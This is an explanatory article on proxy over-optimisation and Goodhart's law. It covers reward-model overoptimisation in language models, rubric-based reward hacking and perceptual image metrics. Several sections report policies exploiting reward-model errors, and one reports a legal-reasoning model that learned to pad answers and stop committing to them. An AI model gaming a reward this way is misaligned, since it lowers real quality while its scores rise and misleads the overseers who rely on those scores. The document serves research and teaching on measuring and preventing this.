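# Whether replacing a proxy objective with a better-matched one avoids over-optimisation

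## What is a proxy objective, and what does it mean to over-optimise one?

A proxy objective, or proxy, is a measurable score that engineers train a system to improve because the thing they want from it is too costly or too vague to measure directly. For example, engineers might train a neural network to remove blur from photographs. People want the resulting pictures to look right, but in the simplest set-up the training program adjusts the network to reduce pixel error, the average difference between corresponding pixels in the network's picture and a sharp photograph of the same scene.

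The pixel error does fall, but the pictures stay blurry. Kupyn, Budzan and colleagues (2017), in *DeblurGAN*, attribute this to averaging. Many different sharp photographs could have produced the same blurred one, and a blend of them has the lowest expected squared error. Suppose a pixel on the edge of a roof was equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A network that picks one of the two has an expected squared error of one half. A network that answers mid-grey (0.5) is always wrong, but its squared error is only a quarter. Grey therefore scores better, even though a row of grey pixels makes the edge look blurred. *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) describes the same effect in networks that enlarge small images, where texture comes out too smooth.

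Pixel error can also be large where viewers see no difference. *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* (Johnson, Alahi and Li, 2016) gives the example of two identical images offset by one pixel. The paper instead compares images by passing both through a network already trained to classify photographs and measuring the difference between the network's internal activations. A score of this kind, meant to agree with human judgements of similarity or quality, is called a perceptual metric.

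Kupyn and colleagues made that switch, but they also trained a second network to tell restored photographs from real ones. Without it, the results were still smooth and blurry. *DarkDeblur* (2025), on photographs taken in low light, notes that a perceptual score can introduce faults of its own, such as uneven brightness and visual artefacts, if engineers set it up badly.

### The terms

The true objective is what people want from the output, such as photographs that look right or answers that help. The proxy is the score that training improves instead. Researchers can't measure the true objective directly, so they check results against a third quantity, the gold measure, which stands in for it. The gold measure may be ratings from a panel of human judges or scores from a fixed model used in their place. In the deblurring case, pixel error is the proxy, and viewers' ratings would be a natural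 gold measure. Replacing pixel error with a perceptual metric changes the proxy but not the true objective or the gold measure.

Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where the true objective starts to fall. That point, the peak, is the amount of optimisation at which the gold measure is highest. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, describes how optimisation makes the true objective "get better, then get worse".

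By this definition, the blurred photographs show a mismatch but not yet over-optimisation. A blurred photograph may still look better than the network's input, and the averaging argument does not imply that longer training makes it look worse.

### Goodhart's law and its strong version

The worry about over-optimising a proxy is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it "for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, set this formulation beside later, looser uses. The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with the reformulation in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern with popularising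 it a year later.

The adage leaves open how severe the problem is. The gold measure may keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through a toy model in which the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, half of any gain in the proxy is, on average, a gain in the gold score and the rest is noise, so optimising further never makes the expected result worse.

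The gold measure may also stop rising without falling. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a model in which the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the proxy's error follows an exponential distribution. In this model, past a certain threshold, the proxy keeps rising while the expected goal stays flat, so further optimisation is useless but harmless.

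Performance on the true objective may also fall as the proxy improves. In *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2022) called this the strong version of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a measure effectively makes the thing it was meant to measure worse. One of his examples is paying scientists a cash bonus for every publication, which he links to incorrect or incremental papers. He distinguishes this effect from overfitting, where a model does better on its training data than on new data. An overfitting model can still be improving on new data, whereas the strong version of Goodhart's law involves an absolute decline.

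Sohl-Dickstein goes further and says the goal ends up "much worse than if you had done nothing at all". But a system counts as over-optimised once its performance on the goal has dropped from its peak, even if it still beats its starting point.

Other authors attach "weak" and "strong" to slightly different conditions:

| Gold measure while the proxy rises | Sohl-Dickstein | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
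|---|---|---|---|
| Rises more slowly | No separate name | Very weak | Benign |
| Stops rising | Goodhart's law | Weak | Weak |
| Falls | Strong version | Strong (goal and measure become negatively correlated) | Strong (goal heads for its minimum) |

The difference matters in practice because an engineer may not know when to stop training. Training too long only wastes computing time if the gold measure has flattened, but if the measure is falling, further training makes the product worse while the proxy score improves.

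### Reward models and how systems optimise against them

Developers can train a deblurring network to match a reference photograph, but a chatbot has no single reference answer, since thousands of different answers to one question could be good. Developers therefore train a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A language model with an added output for a single number then learns from many such comparisons to give the preferred answer the higher number. It can then score new answers without human help, and developers use the score as a training target. Lambert notes that this score is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs, because it is based on what labellers preferred in a controlled setting. Human labels are also expensive, so Gao and colleagues replace the human labellers with a large, fixed reward model. It labels the comparisons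 used to train smaller proxy models, and its own score serves as the gold measure.

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The language model does not change, so the strength of the optimisation depends only on n. With n = 1 there is no selection, while with n = 100 the selected answer typically comes from about the top 1 per cent of answers by proxy score. Gao and colleagues used values of n up to 60,000.

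Reinforcement learning changes the language model, which is called the policy in this literature. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The next round starts from the adjusted policy, so the changes add up, and the policy can eventually write answers that the starting model would almost never have produced. Best-of-n only picks among the starting model's own answers, so it searches much closer to that model.

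To say how far a system has moved, researchers use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For each output x that the optimised system produces, they take the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the optimised system, π(x), and its probability under the starting system, π₀(x), and average over outputs:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ln(π(x) / π₀(x))], with x drawn from π.

KL divergence is measured in nats. A divergence of 0 means nothing has changed, and a divergence of 1 nat means the optimised system's outputs are, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable as they were before optimisation. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. The measure works well for comparing runs of one method but is misleading across methods, because reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence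 than best-of-n for a similar effect, and because a policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward.

### The remedy, and two meanings of a better match

Sohl-Dickstein lists six remedies drawn from the methods machine-learning engineers use against overfitting. The first is to "better align proxy goals with desired outcomes". In machine learning, he means using training examples that resemble, as closely as possible, the situations the system will meet in use. Outside machine learning, he means changing laws, incentives and social norms, which he calls the standard approach to engineering social systems. Replacing pixel error with a perceptual metric, or a count of overlapping words with a reward model, applies the same remedy to the score itself.

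His other remedies do not change the proxy. Engineers can penalise departures from what is typical, inject noise, stop early, restrict the system's capacity, or increase its capacity so much that it can satisfy the proxy without extreme behaviour elsewhere. He describes early stopping, rather than a better proxy, as the most effective tool against catastrophic overfitting.

Sohl-Dickstein also writes that, in machine learning, optimising a proxy very efficiently makes the goal worse, and that it mostly does not matter what the goal and the proxy are. If that held without exception, a closer proxy might shift the point at which performance on the goal peaks, but it could never prevent the decline that follows. He concedes in a footnote that the generalisation glosses over a lot of variation, and his post contains no experiment in which one proxy replaces another. Manheim and Garrabrant make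 a more modest claim, that any inexact measure diverges from the goal at its extremes. This does not imply that optimising the measure eventually makes the goal worse.

A proxy can be "better-matched" to the gold measure in two senses. Its scores may agree more closely with the gold measure on ordinary outputs, which nobody has optimised against the proxy. They may also agree more closely on the outputs that a system finds by optimising the proxy, which is called robustness to optimisation. Researchers usually test agreement on ordinary outputs, because those are the outputs they have when they choose a proxy.

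A proxy can match the true objective closely on existing answers and still be over-optimised, as an invented example shows. A company wants a support chatbot whose instructions solve customers' problems. Its staff have already written a thousand such answers, which customers have rated. When two of these answers are compared, the longer one is rated higher 65% of the time, and the one with more numbered steps is rated higher 90% of the time, because staff who set out steps also tend to get the details right. The company therefore replaces length with step count as its proxy and trains the chatbot on it. The chatbot learns to write answers with 300 steps that repeat a useless instruction, such as looking at the router, and these score highly without solving the customer's problem.

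Staff never wrote an answer like that, so the thousand rated answers could not have exposed the flaw. Replacing the length score with the step count greatly improved agreement with customers' ratings on ordinary answers, but it did not make the proxy more robust to optimisation, because the same padding would also have inflated the length score. Conversely, a crude test of whether the router reconnects might match customers' ratings less often than the step count does, but padding could not raise its score.

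Even very high agreement is not enough if selection is strict and the proxy's errors are occasionally very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for such cases is that, with a correlation of ρ between measure and goal, it can be counter-productive to select a smaller top fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1). At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is roughly the top half. At 0.99, it is the top 14 per cent. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent, which is roughly what best-of-100 does, would require a correlation of 0.99995. When the errors follow a normal distribution, the problem arises only under much stricter selection, so two proxies with the same correlation can differ greatly in how much optimisation they withstand.

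The two properties may still tend to rise together. Gao and colleagues hypothesised that reward models with equal validation loss (error in predicting comparisons held back from training) would be equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. They compared validation loss with the gold score after best-of-1,000 selection and found "some weak evidence" for the idea. However, all of their reward models shared one architecture and learned from the labels of one gold model, and replacing one kind of score with another is a much larger change than the differences among these models.

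## How is the loss of true quality measured?

Researchers need the gold measure at many amounts of optimisation to tell whether a closer proxy prevents a decline or only postpones it. Testing only before and after training would miss any peak in between. Running this many tests with human judges is expensive. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that built a cheap simulation of human feedback for training chatbots, spent $242 on crowdworkers for each comparison of a model with a fixed reference model on 805 instructions. At that price, a curve with 20 points costs nearly $5,000, and curves for ten proxies cost nearly $50,000.

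Gao and colleagues wrote that over-optimisation had often been observed but not carefully measured, because collecting human judgements is expensive. They used a fixed gold model in place of human judges, and later studies of reward models have done the same.

### The gold-model design

The gold model has 6 billion parameters. OpenAI had already trained it as the reward model for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The experiment then runs as follows:

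1. A starting policy, usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that has learned from human demonstrations, writes pairs of answers to a broad range of prompts.
2. The gold model scores both answers in each pair, and the researchers always mark the higher-scoring one as preferred. They collect 100,000 such comparisons and hold back a tenth of them for validation.
3. They train proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
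4. They optimise the policy's answers against a proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The gold score plays no part in this step.
5. The gold model scores the answers at each stage, which gives one curve for the proxy score and one for the gold score.

Reward-model scores have no natural zero, because adding 10 to every score leaves every comparison unchanged. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's answers average 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 0.5 then means an improvement of half a standard deviation, and a negative score means optimisation has made the system worse than the starting policy. They also rescaled the proxies' scores to fit the gold model's preferences, so that proxy and gold scores share a scale.

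For best-of-n, researchers can plot the whole curve from one large batch of answers. OpenAI describes the method in a blog post on the mathematics of best-of-n. Researchers generate N answers and rank them by proxy score, from 1 for the worst to N for the best. The answer with rank i has the highest proxy score in a fraction C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n) of all subsets of size n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold scores with these fractions as weights gives the expected gold score for best-of-n. With four answers and n = 2, for example, the weights for ranks 1 to 4 are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

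The averaging matters because gold scores on single questions are erratic, and a clear rise and fall appears only in the average over many questions. Gao and colleagues list the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters scores highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 is "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 is a sentence about a tornado, which has a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 is a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

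### Two curves and their peaks

The horizontal axis of these curves is the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which follows from ranking answers by proxy score. If an answer scores higher than a share u of the starting policy's answers, best-of-n multiplies its probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers.

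This reasoning assumes that the same answer is rarely sampled twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double an output's probability, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.7 nats), however large n becomes. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. It is accurate when every possible answer has a probability far below 1/n². This condition is plausible for long answers and moderate n, but not for one-word answers.

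Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains why the square root is a natural choice. When a policy changes by a small amount, its reward changes in proportion, but its KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Reward should therefore rise roughly linearly with √KL at first, and it did in that paper's training runs.

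With d on the horizontal axis, the gold score R fits these curves:

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α determines the initial gain, and β determines how quickly losses offset it. Researchers fit both coefficients separately for each proxy and optimisation method. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew larger.

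For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score curve is α − 2βd. The slope is zero at the peak, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (The caption to Gao and colleagues' plot of predicted maximum scores gives α/2β, which is the position of the peak rather than its height.) The gold score returns to its starting value at d = α/β, twice as far out as the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β. It is zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). There, α − β ln d equals β, so the peak height is βd.

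An example with invented coefficients shows how a better proxy could help. Suppose a proxy used with best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.25, and a better-matched proxy has the same α but β = 0.125.

| KL divergence (nats) | Approximate n | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 150 | 1 (peak) | 1.5 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.875 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 2 (peak) |

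Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it from 4 nats to 16. Most of the practical benefit comes before the new peak, though. A developer who keeps n at 150 gets a 50% larger improvement in true quality with the closer proxy, whereas reaching the new peak would take about 160,000 times as many answers per prompt. That much selection with the original proxy would cancel the whole improvement.

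The reinforcement-learning curve is far more sensitive to β, because its peak depends exponentially on the ratio α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve peaks at about 7 nats, with a height of 1.4. Halving β to 0.25 moves the peak to about 400 nats and raises its height to 5.

In both formulas, any positive β makes the gold score peak and then fall, eventually below its starting value. A new proxy that lowers β without bringing it to zero therefore only postpones the decline. Preventing it would require a β of zero or a curve of a different shape. The researchers chose these formulas by trying several on their own data, so a positive fitted β doesn't prove that a decline will occur where none has been observed.

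### How well the curves predict

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and only then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000. The curve predicted the new gold scores well. This was a smaller extrapolation than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because the KL divergence rose only from about 6 nats to 10, and d from 2.4 to 3.2.

The evidence for the reinforcement-learning curve is weaker. The researchers fitted its formula to the early part of their runs and checked it against the later part, but they had already seen the later part when they chose the formula. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails when d is close to 0. A version without that fault extrapolated substantially worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

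Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with publicly available models, including a gold model with 7 billion parameters, and reproduced the pattern qualitatively. In some experiments they also flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They stopped at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so measuring with a model is cheaper than using people but still takes substantial computing time. A more recent theoretical paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), starts from the same pattern, in which the gold score first rises with √KL and later declines, and examines how the curve depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

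### The gap between proxy and gold scores

Another way to track the loss is to subtract the gold score from the proxy score. Gao and colleagues treat this proxy–gold gap as a sign of how far the policy is exploiting the proxy's errors. The gap is useful during training because it can widen well before the gold score falls. But a widening gap alone does not mean over-optimisation, since the gold score may still be rising.

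Studies from 2026 apply the idea to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks for each answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 training steps. It tracks the gap between their scores and the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger one rejects. It also argues that constant leniency in the training judge cannot explain why one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, because such leniency would raise the training judge's whole curve by the same amount.

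*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the unanimous verdict of a panel of three judges from different developers as its reference for each criterion. The panel and the training judge use identical rubrics, so the gap between their verdicts isolates the training judge's mistakes but cannot reveal a fault in the rubric, such as a missing criterion.

### Human comparisons and the Bradley–Terry scale

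When people do act as the gold measure, researchers often show them two outputs and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a scale. It gives each system i a score μᵢ and assumes that the probability of a person preferring i to j is

P(i beats j) = exp(μᵢ) / (exp(μᵢ) + exp(μⱼ)).

Suppose viewers prefer system A to system B in 75 of 100 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is higher than B's by ln 3, or about 1.1. Only differences between scores are meaningful. If B beats C equally often, the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A against C, meaning that viewers would prefer A 90% of the time. With many systems, no set of scores will match the choices exactly, so a program searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

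Ding et al. (2020), in *Comparison of Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, used human judgements to compare 11 image metrics as training targets. For each of four tasks, such as removing noise or blur, they trained a separate network on each metric and applied it to 20 test images. Pairing the versions of each image produced for the same task gave 4,400 possible pairs. On each trial, a viewer saw the original between two processed versions and picked the better one. Together, the 25 viewers judged every pair at least five times. The test also included a few pairs with an obvious answer to identify inattentive viewers.

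The formula is an assumption about how people choose, and *PieAPP* (2018) tested it on images. The paper collected 100 responses to each of 630 pairs, fitted the scores, and compared the predicted preference rates with the measured ones. It concluded that the formula describes people's choices accurately.

A Bradley–Terry scale can reveal over-optimisation only if the comparisons include different stages of training. Ding et al. compared finished networks, so their scale ranks the 11 proxies but cannot show whether any network had been better earlier in training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers compared snapshots of a chatbot from several points in its training. The paper reports the results as Elo scores, which use the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. The chatbot improved significantly during training,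 but its scores from the crowdworkers did not match the reward model's predictions.

### Independent held-out scores

A cheaper check is to score the outputs with a second model not used in the optimisation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* split its human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. The researchers trained chatbots against one reward model and graded them with the other. The two scores agreed closely at first, but later the held-out model's score fell behind. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) ran a similar test with best-of-n, using two models trained on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons.

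A divergence of this kind reveals errors that one reward model picked up from its own sample of data, but not errors that both models share. If the labellers tended to favour long answers, for instance, both halves of the data would contain that preference, and the two scores could keep agreeing while the chatbot became increasingly long-winded. The 2022 paper therefore calls its own experiments inconclusive.

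Accuracy on held-out comparisons is even easier to measure, but it only measures agreement on ordinary outputs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and concluded that accuracy alone may not fully reflect over-optimisation.

### Why KL divergence does not compare methods

KL divergence grows at very different rates under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. With best-of-n it grows roughly with the logarithm of n, so 10 nats is close to the practical limit. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Coste and colleagues' best-of-n curves end at 8.4 nats, while their plots for reinforcement learning run to 150. A peak at a higher KL divergence under reinforcement learning therefore does not show that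 the proxy is less prone to over-optimisation under that method.

OpenAI makes the same point in its blog post, writing that "not all nats are equal". In tasks such as summarisation, its researchers could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. For small budgets, best-of-n uses each nat more effectively than reinforcement learning does.

Researchers can instead put the proxy score on the horizontal axis, since the method raises that score directly. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike on this axis, although reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and peaks at a higher gold score. But this axis is awkward for comparing an old proxy with a new one, because the two may score the same answer on unrelated scales. KL divergence, with the optimisation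 method held fixed, is better for that comparison.

A modest KL divergence does not guarantee safety. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation of why policies with high proxy reward and low true reward should be expected even at moderate KL divergence.

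### The gold model is also a proxy

The gold model also makes mistakes. In the riddle about holes and water, it scored the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge. An experiment that treats its scores as the truth counts the pothole as the better answer. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because their design captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels but not the one between the labels and what people really want. They also warn that their results might not transfer to real settings because the errors of different reward models may be correlated.

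A poor stand-in for true quality can hide over-optimisation. *AlpacaFarm* trained chatbots on preference labels from three kinds of source and evaluated each chatbot with judgements from the same kind. With human labels, people's preference for the chatbot's answers rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The same happened with a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose training labels included deliberate random errors. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the preferences, no decline appeared, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than reinforcement learning, which contradicted the human results.

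The GPT-4 annotator matched human majority votes more often than the simulated pool did, but it was more consistent than people are. When the researchers compared single judgements with a majority vote, the error rate was 0.35 for people and 0.1 for GPT-4. They suggest that people's inconsistency leads to a worse reward model, which is easier to over-optimise. If so, Gao and colleagues' error-free labels may make proxies look more robust than they would be with human labels, and Coste and colleagues' flipped labels partly correct for this.

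### When the check shares the proxy's weakness

A check can also fail because it rewards the same features as the proxy. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, on a deliberately crude proxy for good legal reasoning. The proxy counted citations, legal jargon and words. The gold measure was the model's accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks.

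Accuracy fell from 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 7.2%. The model had mostly stopped giving answers, and the share of responses with a properly formatted "yes" or "no" dropped from 90% to 10.9%. The proxy kept rewarding length past the limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the instructions put the answer last, so the answer was often cut off as responses grew to fill the limit. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet tell how much of the collapse is due to this truncation and how much to a learned habit of not committing. They also used only one model and one random seed, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other set-ups.

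The Confidence Theater Score was designed to track how lawyerly a response looks, regardless of whether it is right. It used the same three features as the proxy, and length dominated it. Training raised the average score from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1. Almost every response then scored near the maximum, so the score could no longer help separate right answers from wrong ones. Another check tested whether citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names found in one sample passed, but the check could not establish whether the cases existed.

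Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the proxy. Their Regret Gap comes closer to this because it uses the correct answers. It is the rise in the proxy score since the start of training, minus the rise in the true score multiplied by a conversion factor estimated from the first tenth of training. It ended at about 1.1, so the proxy had gained about 1.1 points with no matching gain in correctness.

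But the true score in that formula gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, 50% of responses were right and 40% wrong, for an average of 0.1. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of about 0.04. Accuracy collapsed, but the score fell by only about 0.06 because the model mostly stopped answering, which removed wrong answers as well as right ones. Whether the gold measure appears to fall or stagnate can therefore depend on how it scores a missing answer.

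In a parallel case, *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics* (Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin, 2022) describes small networks trained to alter pictures so that they would score higher on a chosen image metric after compression. Other metrics usually gave the altered pictures lower scores, which exposed the manipulation. However, when the networks targeted the perceptual metric LPIPS, a similar metric called DISTS did not detect the damage. This may be because both rely on the internal activations of an image-recognition network. The best detectors were PSNR, which is pixel error on a logarithmic scale, and SSIM, an older measure of local structure. Both agree too poorly with viewers to serve as measures of quality, but they could detect the manipulation because it did not raise their scores.

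## Does training on a perceptual metric instead of pixel error produce better images?

As the roof-edge example showed, squared pixel error favours a blurred blend when the input leaves several sharp pictures possible. The same thing happens with any set of possible values. If the true value is x and the network answers a, the expected error splits into two parts:

E[(x − a)²] = Var(x) + (E[x] − a)².

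The expected squared error of a pixel is the variance of its possible values plus the squared difference between the model's output and their mean. The output doesn't affect the variance, and the second term is zero only when the output equals the mean. More training therefore brings the output closer to an average of the possible images than to a sharp image.

Absolute pixel error is lowest at the median instead of the mean, which leads to a related fault. Suppose a white wire one pixel wide runs down a black background, and the input shows only that the wire lies in one of three neighbouring columns, each equally likely. For each row of pixels, the expected errors are:

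| Answer | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| A white pixel in one of the columns | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Dark grey (0.33) in all three columns | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| No wire | 1 | 1 |

The photograph contains a single sharp wire, but squared error favours a faint smear and absolute error favours removing the wire.

### What the perceptual metrics compute

SSIM (structural similarity) compares small matching regions of two images in three respects: brightness, contrast and structure. Structure here means how closely the patterns of light and dark correlate. For brightness, if the two regions have mean pixel values m₁ and m₂, the comparison is

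(2m₁m₂ + c) / (m₁² + m₂² + c).

This equals 1 when the means match and falls as they diverge. The small constant c prevents division by zero. MS-SSIM compares contrast and structure at several resolutions, but brightness only at the coarsest.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes each image. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, defined it in four steps:

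1. Pass both images through a network already trained on another task, such as classifying photographs, and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the activations to unit length.
3. Subtract one image's activations from the other's, multiply each channel by a learned weight, and square the result.
4. Average over positions and add up the channels and layers.

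*Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) points out that the version built on VGG, a widely used classification network, generalises the perceptual loss of Johnson and colleagues.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements to set the channel weights. For most of these, people chose which of two distorted image patches was closer to an original. Before this calibration, distances in three classification networks already agreed with people's choices 67 to 69% of the time, compared with about 63% for both squared pixel error and SSIM. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. A network with random weights did little better than the older metrics.

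The researchers also tried adjusting all of the network's weights, instead of only the channel weights, to fit the human judgements. This raised agreement with the judgements on the kinds of distortion used in training, but on the outputs of real deblurring, enlarging and colouring programs, agreement fell below that of the unadjusted network.

DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity) also uses VGG, but it compares statistics of each whole layer channel, in the style of SSIM, instead of matching activations position by position. Replacing one patch of grass with another therefore barely changes the score. *Image Quality Assessment* (2020), which introduced the metric, reports rank correlations above 0.9 with viewers' judgements on two collections of textures, where 1 would mean identical orderings. LPIPS reaches 0.66 and 0.39 on the same collections. DISTS also includes the image's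 own pixels as an extra layer, so that only identical images get a perfect score.

### A limit that applies to every distance from a reference

SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS all measure a distance from a reference photograph, as pixel error does. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that no such distance can fully remove the conflict between accuracy and realism. They distinguish two quantities:

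- Distortion is the average distance between the restored image and the original, by any chosen measure.
- Perceptual quality is how closely the distribution of restored images matches the distribution of natural photographs. It does not depend on similarity to the original.

The second definition corresponds to a test in which an observer must tell real photographs from restored ones. If the distributions of real and restored photographs match exactly, even an ideal observer is right only half the time.

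Their main theorem concerns the best realism that any algorithm can reach at a given level of distortion. Allowing more distortion improves this optimum until perfect realism is within reach. An algorithm already at the limit can therefore reduce its distortion only by producing less realistic images. The trade-off is steepest where distortion is lowest. The theorem applies to any measure of distortion, including pixel error, SSIM and distances between network activations.

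A distance that does not reward averaging can still produce the wrong mix of images. Blau and Michaeli tested this with a score that counts only exact matches, so the best strategy is to guess the single most probable original. They added noise to a set of images containing about one blank for every ten handwritten digits. As the noise increased, the restored images were more often blank, because the blanks are all identical while the digits are thousands of different images, which makes a blank the safest guess. The restored images were sharp, but too many were blank.

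Different images can produce the same network activations, so several restorations may tie for the lowest distance between activations. Blau and Michaeli proved that, in any such tie, at least one of the optimal algorithms fails to reproduce the distribution of natural images, and minimising the distance does not rule that algorithm out.

Perfect realism requires at most doubling the squared error, and the roof edge is a case that reaches this maximum. A network that outputs black or white at random, half the time each, reproduces the true distribution of pixel values and has an expected error of 0.5, twice the 0.25 for grey.

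Blau and Michaeli then compared 16 super-resolution algorithms, which enlarged images fourfold. They measured realism with NIQE, an automatic score that needs no reference image, and distortion with six distances, including one between VGG activations. No algorithm had both the lowest distortion and the best realism, whichever distance was used. The conflict tended to be milder for distances that capture the content of an image. Among weaker algorithms, lower distortion could accompany better realism, but among those closest to the limit, it came with worse realism. A distance can therefore seem a good guide to realism on ordinary outputs but become a bad one as optimisation approaches the limit.

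*An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) presents the theorem as a strong argument against the hope that artefacts will disappear as distances become more perceptual. It adds that the amount of conflict depends on the distance and the measure of realism chosen. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes later compression work that adds realism as a separate constraint alongside distortion, instead of relying on a better distance alone.

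The theorem still leaves considerable room for a better distance measure to improve images. It limits the best possible algorithms, and a network far from that limit can reduce distortion and improve perceptual quality at the same time. The theorem's definition of perceptual quality also covers only part of what most people want from a restored photograph, since a program that ignored its input and returned a random natural photograph would meet it perfectly.

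### Better scores and worse images

Ding and colleagues compared image metrics as training targets, starting with a task that has a known perfect answer. For each of 17 metrics, they had an optimiser adjust a starting image, either random noise or a JPEG-compressed copy of a photograph, to reduce its distance from the original photograph.

The score improved substantially every time. The optimiser recovered the photograph with MS-SSIM, DISTS and two error-based metrics (PAMSE and NLPD). With many other metrics, the final image looked worse than the starting image, often with artefacts specific to the metric. In some cases, optimisation further damaged a JPEG that had mild compression faults, even though its score improved.

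Ding and colleagues attribute this to many-to-one mappings, which they call surjective. Many metrics reduce each image to a smaller set of features and compare those, so two different images can have the same features and receive a perfect score. An injective mapping gives every image different features.

Suppose a metric compares only the average brightness of each block of four pixels. A uniform mid-grey block and a black-and-white checkerboard both average 0.5, so the metric gives them the same score. If the optimiser starts from noise, it can stop once every block has the right average, leaving noise within the blocks. Starting from a JPEG helps because the image already has roughly the right brightness in each area. Ding and colleagues found that the metrics they tested generally recovered more structure from a JPEG than from noise.

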